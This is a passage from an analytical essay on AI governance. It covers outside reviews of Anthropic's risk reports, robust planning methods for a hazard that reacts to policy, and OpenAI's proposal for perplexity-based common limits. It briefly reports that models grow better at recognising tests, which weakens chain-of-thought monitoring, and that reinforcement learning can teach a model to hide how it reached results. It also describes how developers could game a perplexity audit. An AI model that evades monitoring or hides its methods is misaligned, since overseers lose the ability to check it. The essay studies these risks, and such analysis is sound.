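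The review of the August report found that Anthropic's public and private versions differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own staff did, and nobody outside the company would have known about the difference without METR's access.

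The terms of access still favour the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a separate review from October, that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their work or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. In November, METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Some secrecy may be justified, because details that let the public check a safety claim could also help other developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

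Reviews also take time. METR published its assessment 113 days after the date that the August report covered, slightly longer than its estimate of how long AI time horizons take to double. In its rules, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. Meeting that deadline would shorten the delay, but a review would still mostly describe models that the company had already started to replace.

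Independent measurement could help more than a review of finished reports. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators could then see a change in the pace of research without waiting for the company to report it.

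At present, Anthropic grades much of its own work. One goal in its safety roadmap was to find ways past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared its own results with theirs and declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early. That conclusion may have been right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review of one of the company's risk assessments by its own AI model, Claude, so the review is hardly independent.

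Self-monitoring can also miss simple faults. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one filter's coverage that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but an outside team with continuous access might have found it sooner, though outsiders overlook things too.

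Employees are another check. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, its policy also gave all staff with regular clearance the complete Risk Report. It now guarantees the complete version to at least 200 people and a lightly redacted one to the rest. This protects secrets in a growing company, but fewer people can now tell when the public version is misleading.

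Legal duties to disclose may produce information that voluntary reports do not. Zinner found the threshold determination only in Anthropic's share prospectus, with no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. But a prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to their money, so it does not have to explain which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and this one did not.

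These checks make it harder for a developer to hide a crossed threshold, but the developer still decides what to do about it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report if the case for continuing depends largely on the risks that other developers already pose. The policy recommends that third parties ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, but METR could not have made the company wait. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, reported to a regulator that could penalise a factory or close it.

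## Which planning methods can represent a hazard that reacts?

Even a regulator that could halt a developer would need to estimate what the halt would achieve. Rivals might carry on, speed up or stop too, and dangerous capabilities would arrive at a different time in each case. Robust decision making (RDM) can represent these reactions if planners calculate the arrival date separately for each plan instead of fixing it beforehand. Planners and economists already do something similar for lakes, energy technology, factories and shared water supplies, though few of their models include a rival who can read the plan.

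### The arrival date as an output

To represent a hazard that reacts, an RDM analyst can take the arrival date out of X, the outside uncertainties, and have the model in R calculate it. X then holds only underlying states, such as how strongly better algorithms depend on chips for experiments and how each rival would respond to each plan. The analyst runs every plan in every underlying state and gets an arrival date and a loss each time. This avoids the reversed ranking of plans that a fixed arrival date can produce.

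The entries about rivals in X have to be rules for how rivals would react. One such rule is "A rival would double its spending if the leader paused for more than three months", which is true or false whichever plan the government chooses. An event such as "A rival doubles its spending in 2027" cannot go in X because it may be a result of the plan.

Existing software can represent a hazard that reacts, but analysts have seldom used it this way. One such tool is the EMA Workbench, a free programming library. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), a survey of decision-support methods, lists it for problems of deep uncertainty. *Multichoice Modeling* (2026), a paper on business strategy, combines a large set of possible choices with uncertainty that those choices influence, and describes the combination as rare.

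RDM researchers do, however, have a standard test problem in which the planner causes the hazard. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, used it to compare three ways of searching for a plan. An imaginary town profits from activities that pollute a shallow lake. Some pollution also washes in naturally, and the lake removes part of the total each year. If the pollution passes a threshold, the lake can shift permanently to a dirty state. In the usual version of the problem, the pollution next year is

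X + a + X^q / (1 + X^q) − b × X + natural inflow

where X is the pollution now, a is what the town adds, b is the share the lake removes each year, and q sets how abruptly the lake bed releases old pollution back into the water. With q = 2 and no further inflow, the lake tips at a level of 0.54 if b is 0.42, and at 0.33 if b is 0.3. The town does not know b and cannot change it, so b belongs in X. The year in which the lake tips depends on both b and the town's decisions, so the model calculates it.

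Bartholomew and Kwakkel found that searches that took more account of robustness produced more robust plans, but those plans did worse in individual scenarios. Letting the town adjust its pollution as it learned made plans more robust but didn't reduce that loss of performance. The lake problem is a useful template for AI because it treats the date of the disaster as an output. But the lake responds only to what the town releases, while a rival developer can also respond to what a government announces or to what it expects the government to do.

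### Actions meant to change the hazard

RAND developed assumption-based planning mainly for the US Army. Its main idea is that planners should face their organisation's uncertainties openly. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out five steps. Planners list a plan's assumptions, then pick out those that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan depends heavily on them, and vulnerable to plausible events. For each of these, they choose signposts to warn that the assumption is failing, "shaping actions" to influence outside conditions and so whether it fails, and "hedging actions" to prepare for its failure. Early examples of shaping actions came from Army planning and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell.

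Suppose a developer's plan assumes that a rival will not cross a threshold before the developer's safeguards are ready. The plan's signpost might be the rival's test scores. Lobbying for a law that slows both companies would be a shaping action, and buying stronger computer security early would be a hedge.

Dynamic adaptive planning, a later method, also uses shaping actions and adds triggers for contingency measures. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, put both methods in the same category because each supplements a main plan with actions to protect it.

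Both methods give planners a structured list, which a committee can produce without calculations or a computer model. But planners label each action by its purpose, which can hide its other effects. A government might list as a hedge a national laboratory that builds dangerous models to study them, although the laboratory could make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Even a signpost can bring a hazard forward, as when the mapping of woodpecker habitat in Boiling Spring Lakes led residents to cut down their pines. Planners can reduce this risk by asking how every action on the list would affect the assumptions, including those meant only as hedges or signposts.

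People are poor at answering that question in their heads. Kwakkel and Haasnoot argue for using simulations mainly because, in experiments they cite, people managing complex systems ignored feedback and delays.

### Subsidies that change the pace of technology

Edmundo Molina-Perez built a simulation of this kind for a 2016 study at RAND's graduate school. The study examined how carbon taxes, subsidies and the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, could spread clean energy fast enough to limit warming to two degrees. It is the closest existing model for a study of AI policy, because the pace of technological progress in the simulation depends on the policy.

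*Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges* (Molina-Perez, Esquivel-Flores and Zamora-Maldonado, 2020) explains the mechanism. Entrepreneurs choose between research on clean energy and on fossil fuels. If investors put a value V₁ on clean research and V₂ on fossil research, the share of entrepreneurs who choose clean research is e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂). The growth rate of clean technology is proportional to that share. If the two values start equal and a subsidy then raises V₁ by 1, the share rises from 50% to 73%, and clean technology improves almost one and a half times as fast.

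The pace of clean technology is therefore an output. The inputs in X, which subsidies don't change, include how much research improves each technology, how easily developing countries can adopt it, how readily clean energy can replace fossil fuels, and how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The 2016 study combined 12 versions of the climate with 300 combinations of seven technological factors into 3,600 futures, and tested seven policies alongside a baseline with no additional action.

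No policy did well in every future. An international carbon tax could start the move away from fossil fuels, but in many futures the move was too slow to meet the two-degree limit. Uncertainty about technology affected success as much as uncertainty about the climate did, and planners could not have discovered this if they had assumed a fixed pace of technological change.

Molina-Perez then looked for the policy with the least regret in each group of futures, excluding any that cost more than a 10% limit, and linked the results into an adaptive plan. The plan begins with separate carbon taxes in rich and developing countries. The next step, in futures where clean energy is a poor substitute for fossil fuels and the climate responds weakly to carbon dioxide, depends on which kind of research yields more. If clean research yields more and developing countries can easily adopt the results, each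 region can pay for its own subsidies. If adoption is harder, the regions need joint funding through the Green Climate Fund. If fossil research yields more, every remaining policy exceeds the cost limit.

The conditions for changing policy are all underlying states, such as the returns to research, so the carbon tax cannot trigger the next step by changing them. The tax could set off a trigger based on the amount of clean energy in use. The drawback is that planners cannot measure the returns to research directly and have to estimate them from results that the policy has already influenced.

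Analysts could replace the entrepreneurs with AI developers and the carbon tax with a tax on computation, but they would have to change how the model represents followers. In Molina-Perez's model, developing countries only copy. Their technology improves in proportion to how far behind they are, so they can approach the rich countries but never overtake them. Using the same equation for AI would settle the main dispute about pauses by assumption, because no rival could pass a leader that paused for a year, and the pause would always delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by the full year.

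### Ranges that move with the decision

In Zhang and Feng's robust optimisation, a decision can change the range of an uncertain quantity. They tried the method on a factory machine that starts with 40 units of useful life and loses between 4 and 25 units in each period it runs. Only an inspection shows how much it has lost. An upgrade lowers the maximum loss to 12 units per period. A computer searches for the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost that keeps the machine working at every rate of wear within these limits.

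When the upgrade was too expensive to be worthwhile, the best schedule included an inspection after the first period. If the machine had lost 8 units or more, the operators had to repair it in the next period. Otherwise, they could wait one period longer. When the upgrade was cheap enough to buy, the first inspection could wait until the end of the second period, and a machine with little wear could run without repair until the sixth. Slowing a hazard therefore changes how often planners need to check it. Similarly, a limit on computation might let a government safely test AI models less often.

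Adjusting the schedule to the inspection results cut the worst-case cost by about 3%. It also raised the computing time from seven minutes to nearly four hours, for a single machine over seven periods.

The method suits a hazard that wears or grows, but it represents a rival only crudely, because it protects the plan against the worst value in the range even if a rival would harm itself by choosing that value. Planners also have to specify how far each decision moves the limits of the range. A manufacturer can test this for a machine, but nobody has comparable tests for AI developers.

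### Partners who might leave

Water planners have a better way to represent organisations with their own interests. *Advancing Regional Water Supply Management and Infrastructure Investment Pathways* simulates six utilities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina that could share water and pay for new reservoirs and pipes together. In the simulations, each utility's risks depended heavily on what the others did. Common measures of robustness could also have large unintended effects on fairness between the utilities. The study recommends agreements that limit "counterparty risk", the risk that a partner's actions will cause losses for the rest.

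A defection analysis measures how much each partner would gain by breaking such an agreement. The analyst first calculates each partner's result if everyone follows the plan. A computer then searches for the actions that would give one partner the best result while the others keep to the plan. The difference between that partner's two results is its gain from defecting. The analyst repeats this for every partner in every future and records how much each defection harms the others.

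For example, suppose three towns share a reservoir and each gains 10 if all of them follow the rules. If one town takes too much water, it gains 12 and the others gain 6 each. An analyst who assumes compliance will report a total benefit of 30. But each town can gain 2 more by taking too much, and if one does, the total falls to 24.

Partners can also cause trouble without meaning to. *Evaluating Implementation Uncertainties and Defining Safe Operating* examines how a shared plan performs when utilities do not carry out their parts exactly as agreed. In California, *Resilient water infrastructure partnerships in institutionally complex systems* found that the partners in a canal and groundwater project could face such uneven financial risks that the partnership might not survive. Compared with ordinary planning, a computer search found partnerships with much larger water benefits and a fraction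 of the financial risk. Who joins an agreement and on what terms can therefore be levers in L, alongside the infrastructure the partners build.

Another approach calculates each partner's response from its interests. *Does Information Asymmetry Impact Sub-Regions' Cooperation of Regional Water Resource Allocation?* models the Qujiang River Basin in China, where a basin authority allocates water while anticipating that the managers of each sub-region will then do what is best for their own area. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. In the model, cooperation and shared information increased the benefits for the cooperating areas and for the basin as a whole.

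This removes the need to guess each response, but the analyst has to know what each party wants. In the Qujiang model, every party wants economic benefits, which are fairly easy to measure. An AI developer may care about revenue, prestige, safety and not losing to a rival, and its leaders may disagree about how much each matters. Water utilities sign contracts that courts can enforce, and they will still depend on the same rivers in ten years, whereas an AI developer that defects from a joint pause might gain a permanent lead.

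### Putting probabilities on a catastrophe

Economists who model catastrophes usually give them probabilities, and some let policy change those probabilities. In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger modeled a climate that changes abruptly and irreversibly at some unknown temperature. Further warming might cross that threshold, and if it doesn't, policymakers learn that the threshold is higher.

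Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4 degrees of warming. Going from 1 to 1.3 degrees carries a 10% risk of crossing it. If nothing happens, the threshold must be between 1.3 and 4 degrees, so the next 0.3 degrees carries a risk of 0.3/2.7, or 11%. A policymaker can weigh that risk against the cost of cutting emissions at every step. Lemoine and Traeger found that the possibility of such a threshold lowered the best peak temperature by up to half a degree. In a 2016 study with three thresholds that could trigger one another, the possibility of crossing them nearly doubled the best present-day carbon tax.

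Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a powerful new technology may turn out to be open to disastrous misuse. Policy determines how many industries depend on the technology by the time people find out, but not whether it can be misused. They conclude that industries should adopt it gradually. If the damage would grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can even be a reason for slower adoption. The model takes the pace of that progress as given, so it can help a government decide how quickly to let hospitals and banks use AI, but not whether to slow the developers.

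With probabilities, planners can work out how much an extra year of delay is worth, how much to spend on information, and whether a small chance of disaster outweighs a certain benefit. A regret calculation without probabilities can't be used to make the last comparison, because it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one.

The best carbon tax depends on the probabilities of crossing the threshold, which nobody has measured. Lemoine and Traeger also modelled a policymaker who distrusts those probabilities, and the best tax rose only slightly. This suggests that the tax is not very sensitive to such distrust, but the model kept its other assumptions, including that there is no further risk of tipping once warming stops. An AI developer that stops improving its models does not end the risk in the same way, because rivals continue and criminals can still misuse existing models.

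Planners who doubt their model can instead compare policies across several models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this with models of the climate and economy, without assigning a probability to any of them, and concludes that policies robust to model uncertainty cut emissions faster. Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff looked for energy research budgets that perform well across conflicting models and expert opinions, and found common ground for large investments in solar power and electricity from plant material. People planning for AI could likewise look for policies that work across their competing models, even if they never agree on how likely a rival is to race.

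### A stress test of a one-year pause

An invented example shows how the repaired method works. A leading developer is about to cross a dangerous capability threshold, and its government is considering ordering a 12-month pause. The order would not bind the only rival, which is 3 or 12 months behind. The rival might ignore the pause, use it to halve its lag, or pause for 12 months too. If the rival keeps working, the order delays the capability's arrival by the length of the pause or the rival's remaining lag, whichever is shorter.

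| Rival's lag at the start | Delay if rival ignores the pause | Delay if rival halves its lag | Delay if rival pauses too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |

A longer lag adds nine months to the delay if the rival ignores the pause, four and a half if it speeds up, and nothing if it joins in. The rival's response changes the delay by up to ten and a half months when the lag is short and up to six when it is long. In this example, not knowing the response could therefore lead to a larger error than not knowing the lag, although other response rules would give different figures. Researchers regularly publish estimates of the lag, but there is very little evidence about the response.

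Suppose each month of delay is worth 1 unit and the 12-month pause costs 5 units. The government could instead stockpile vaccines and protective masks, for a net benefit of 4 units no matter when dangerous capabilities arrive. The table also includes a flexible pause, which ends as soon as the rival catches up and costs 5/12 of a unit per month.

| Underlying state | 12-month pause | Flexible pause | Stockpile |
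|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months behind, ignores | −2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 3 months behind, halves its lag | −3.5 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 3 months behind, pauses too | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 12 months behind, ignores | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 12 months behind, halves its lag | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 12 months behind, pauses too | 7 | 7 | 4 |

If the government can adopt only one measure, the 12-month pause beats the stockpile in three of the six states, but the pause's largest regret is 7.5, compared with 3 for the stockpile. If the government can adopt both, it should buy the stockpile in every state and need only decide whether to add a pause.

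The 12-month pause loses value when the rival keeps working and its remaining lag is under five months. RDM analysts would respond by redesigning the plan, with changes such as the flexible pause, which ends once the rival has drawn level. Ending the pause then saves money without shortening the delay. The flexible pause has a positive value in all six states, and its largest regret is 3.1, almost as low as the stockpile's.

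This improvement depends on the government knowing when the rival has caught up, which is difficult because developers keep their strongest models private. The rival might also respond differently to the new plan. For example, it could hide its progress to make the leader wait longer, or it could have less reason to hurry because the leader will restart as soon as the rival catches up.

Even rough probabilities can help. Suppose the rival is three months behind and will join the pause with probability p and otherwise ignore it. The average value of the 12-month pause is 7p − 2 × (1 − p), or 9p − 2. The pause is better than doing nothing if p is above about 22%, and better than the stockpile if p is above about 67%.

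### Guessed responses, too many cases and rivals who read the model

No evidence supports the assumption that a rival would halve its lag, which was just a convenient number. The response rules in a real study would be better informed but still partly guesses. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September 2026 was too short to show how rivals would respond to a long one.

Planners who cannot choose between theories of how people behave can test a plan against all of them. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes a study of the ageing Dutch population that used three models of how public support for reform develops. Another study, of home-grown terrorism, built three models from competing explanations of how people become terrorists. For AI, one model might assume that rivals copy the leader, another that they race whenever they see a chance to win, and another that they hold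 back when others do. A plan that works in all three models is more trustworthy than one that works only in the model the analyst prefers, but all three could be wrong.

According to the same article, RDM relies on decision-makers largely agreeing about what the system is and which results matter. Changing the model later is possible but often expensive. A developer and a government may disagree about whether a year's delay is a benefit. If so, they would have to settle that, or run the analysis with both valuations, before arguing over how a rival would respond.

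Calculating the arrival date also takes more computing, especially if the analyst searches for the best version of each policy. For their 2020 study, Molina-Perez and colleagues combined 12 climate scenarios, 10 assumptions about how easily clean energy replaces fossil fuels, and 5 discount rates, which measure how much less people value later benefits, into 600 futures. Finding the best settings for nine policy regimes in each future took 5,400 searches of about 10,000 runs each, or about 54 million runs. Bartholomew and Kwakkel say that robust planning studies use from a few hundred to several million scenarios.

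The number of cases grows quickly when rivals can respond to each plan. If four rivals can each respond to five plans in three ways, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sets of responses. Analysts can avoid most of them by assigning each rival one of three types, such as copier, racer or reciprocator, that determines its response to every plan. That leaves 3⁴, or 81, combinations. However, the analyst may then miss a rival that would join a three-month pause but race during a longer one.

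Publishing a plan creates the limit that is hardest to remove. Kwakkel and Haasnoot explain that planners announce an adaptive plan together with the rules for changing it. On the Thames, this lets landowners and engineers prepare. A rival would also learn from a published AI stress test which response makes a pause fail. If it wanted the leader's government to abandon the pause, it could threaten to speed up, whether or not it was able to.

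The leading developer could also misuse the model by assuming that rivals will always race, which could make any pause look pointless. Outsiders would have little evidence to contradict this assumption. Keeping the model secret would make the problem worse, because outsiders could not see the assumption.

Analysts can allow for some of this by treating publication as part of the plan. They would test a secret and a published version of each plan, letting the rival choose its best response to the published one. The pause in the example might do much worse if published, but the stockpile should do about as well, because vaccines still protect people after a rival has read the plan.

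## Can shared triggers and limits hold?

A rival who can read a developer's plan is less of a threat if the plan also binds the rival. A developer that pauses alone can delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by no more than its lead. If all the leading developers stop at the same point, none can overtake the others, and the delay lasts until someone outside the group catches up.

Suppose two developers reach a shared limit and face the same payoffs as the two states in the sabotage example. Each gains one point by carrying on, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. If inspectors catch a breach with probability v and fine the offender F points, the expected fine is v × F points, so each developer does better to stop when v × F is above 1. With a fine of 2 points, inspectors have to catch more than half of all breaches.

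Even without fines, developers can deter breaches by threatening to all resume work if they discover one. Suppose a developer gains 10 from each month of secret training and loses 25 if the agreement collapses. Monthly inspections limit the gain to 10, which is less than the loss, but quarterly inspections let it reach 30, which makes cheating worthwhile. If AI speeds up research, a month's head start becomes more valuable and inspectors have to visit more often.

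A shared limit therefore needs a measure that all the developers accept, a way to verify it, and a response to breaches. It must also cover anyone who could soon catch up. Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments depend on evidence about rivals that nobody has a duty to collect, and a shared limit could create that duty. It would also give developers a definite line, which should help because players in the threshold experiments cooperated less when they did not know where the danger began.

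### Perplexity as a common measure

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that Amodei's September 2026 call for developers to slow down together raised the question of how to measure their pace. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring how well AI models predict text. He argues that models owe most of their abilities to a single process, learning to predict a very large body of text, so this measure should track their general ability.

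That measure is perplexity. A tester takes a text that the model did not see in training and splits it into N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model estimates the probability of each possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, p₂ the second, and so on, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of that number. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss that OpenAI published. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on perplexity is a floor that developers agree not to go below.

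Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects new transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. At the pace METR calculated for 2026, a model at 0.8 would reach 0.7 in under eight months.

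Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not pass a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse as models improve, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests.

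Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they treat human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

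Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models over time. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Testers can correct for this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead.

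OpenAI and Anthropic also each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the levels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for testing every developer (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, because that comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the loss and capability score of several OpenAI models.

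| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same problem on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

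Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change a model's loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. Developers normally want good test scores, but this limit would give them a reason to want bad ones. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it assigns that letter zero probability.

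A subtler trick might go unnoticed. If a developer trained its model to treat one token in a hundred as very unlikely, adding 10 to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.1. That would raise a model's loss from 0.69 to 0.79, out of the range that worries Pachocki. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training data and algorithms, or briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. They would find it harder to judge a change made in good faith that happened to raise the loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

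The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model may learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend, or to hide how it got them. The limit might then slow AI development but make the resulting models less safe.

Ivanov concludes from a study of openly available models that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the results also apply to closed models. A capability due in 12 months would then take about 23 months, or between 16 and 34 across the study's range. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because developers would put more effort into the methods still available to them.

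Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then design smarter systems despite the cap. They also worry about an overhang of unused algorithms. Someone could steal these algorithms, or a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly.

They still support the cap. In their view, it would buy time even if progress sped up afterwards, and developers could amend a basic standard as they found its weaknesses. They would prefer the cap to also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. This would make the delay more durable, but inspectors would have to monitor thousands of small experiments as well as a few large training runs.

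### What the proposals leave open

Neither OpenAI essay states where the first limit should be. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. When critics raised the problem of comparing tokens, several people at OpenAI replied that the company was not making a specific proposal. That is reasonable for a first discussion, but companies do not yet have an agreement to follow without a specific limit, an inspector and a penalty.

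The condition for moving past a limit matters as much as the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is. If he is right, a developer that wants to continue will press for a weaker standard of proof, and one that is behind may ask for a standard that nobody can meet.

The United States has already created one place to settle these questions. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Altman thinks discussing perplexity could help the companies meet their promise to set common standards.

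The accord provides for independent audits, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump planned a ten-person oversight board. The audits and the board could supply the verification that OpenAI's essays lack. But the commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The six signatories do not include any Chinese developer or Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open model in Raschka's comparison.

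### What legal compute thresholds show

Legislators have already used a single number to identify risky AI models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. A 2025 California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later reinforcement learning. Neither law requires a developer to stop training at the threshold.

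By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below California's computation threshold, so the threshold would miss some of the models the law is meant to cover. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to train its models efficiently whatever the law required, since using less computation costs less. A company with one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer under the California law, so some of its duties continue.

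The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations may still cover these models, because a model under 10²⁶ can be well above it. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations will take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. The laws allow for some updating. The Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it, and California's technology department has to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

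Perplexity is better than computation in this respect because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers it for that reason. But measures that track the danger more directly tend to be available later. A developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to use before a training run starts, but learns the perplexity only during the run. It can test for most dangerous abilities only once it has a model, and may need months of records to see whether AI has sped up its research.

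Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers would then need a rule for what to do when only some of the measures cross their limits. Suppose three independent measures each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time and flag a harmless one 10% of the time. If developers stop when any measure crosses its limit, they miss only 2.7% of dangerous models but stop for 27% of harmless ones. If they stop only when all three cross, they stop for just 0.1% of harmless models but miss 66% of dangerous ones.

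Real measures often fail for the same reason, so combining them helps less than this suggests. For example, two tests based on pretraining will both miss gains from reinforcement learning.

### A register of planned responses

Even a good measure is of little use if nobody knows what to do when it passes its threshold. Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, proposes a register in which organisations would record if-then plans for specified AI emergencies. For example, a developer might commit to calling a named government office within an hour if it finds a model able to break into power grids, and the office might commit to warning the grid operators that day.

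Writing the plans down together could expose gaps, such as a developer and the government each assuming that the other will warn hospitals. The written plans would also give rivals advance notice, which can make a race less intense.

Mengesha argues that organisations underinvest in this kind of preparation because they bear the costs while everybody shares the benefits. Suppose a plan costs a developer 5 to prepare and benefits each of ten organisations, including the developer, by 3. The total benefit is 30, but the developer loses 2. A government could correct this by paying for the plan, or by requiring an entry from any company that wants public contracts.

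A developer required to file a plan could still file a vague one, such as a promise to "take appropriate action". Officials could ask for a named person, a deadline and a regular drill, as they already do for many nuclear power stations. But attackers could learn from a detailed public entry, and rivals could learn how long the developer would pause. The register would probably need a confidential part, but enough people at the other organisations would have to see it to coordinate their plans.

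### Who should own the trigger?

The owner of a trigger decides whether a measurement has crossed the threshold and whether the response can end. A developer has the best information and can act within minutes. But because it considers mainly its own losses, it will wait for much stronger signs of danger than an outside judge would before it stops.

An outside evaluator has less to lose from a pause and can apply the same test to every company. But it sees only what the companies show it, and METR's experience suggests that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding but can't make anyone act on it. Evaluators that depend on developers for access may also hesitate to use a trigger if doing so would end that access.

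Governments can compel access, apply rules to every developer in their territory and punish a breach. But they move more slowly and may want AI to advance for economic or military reasons. The president who announced the White House accord was also promoting the rapid expansion of data centres. A government with sole control of the trigger might set it too high, or use it against a company it disliked.

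Dividing the work would avoid some of these weaknesses. Evaluators with a legal right of access could test the models, and a result above the published limit could automatically start a short pause. The government would enforce the pause and have to publish its reasons for ending it early. Developers could still stop sooner. This arrangement resembles the Gujarat pollution audits more than any existing AI agreement. It would still fail if the evaluators' tests were poor.

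In April 2026, Altman accepted part of the case for outside involvement. He wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not say who would decide that such a period had begun.

### Measures that help whenever the capability arrives

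Some protective measures need no trigger because they are worth having whenever dangerous capabilities arrive. Frelinger and Mueller's *AGI Rideout* strategy relies on such measures. A country could repair weak software, keep backups that hackers cannot reach, and train hospital and power station staff to work without computers. Masks and air filters work against many germs, including ones nobody has identified yet.

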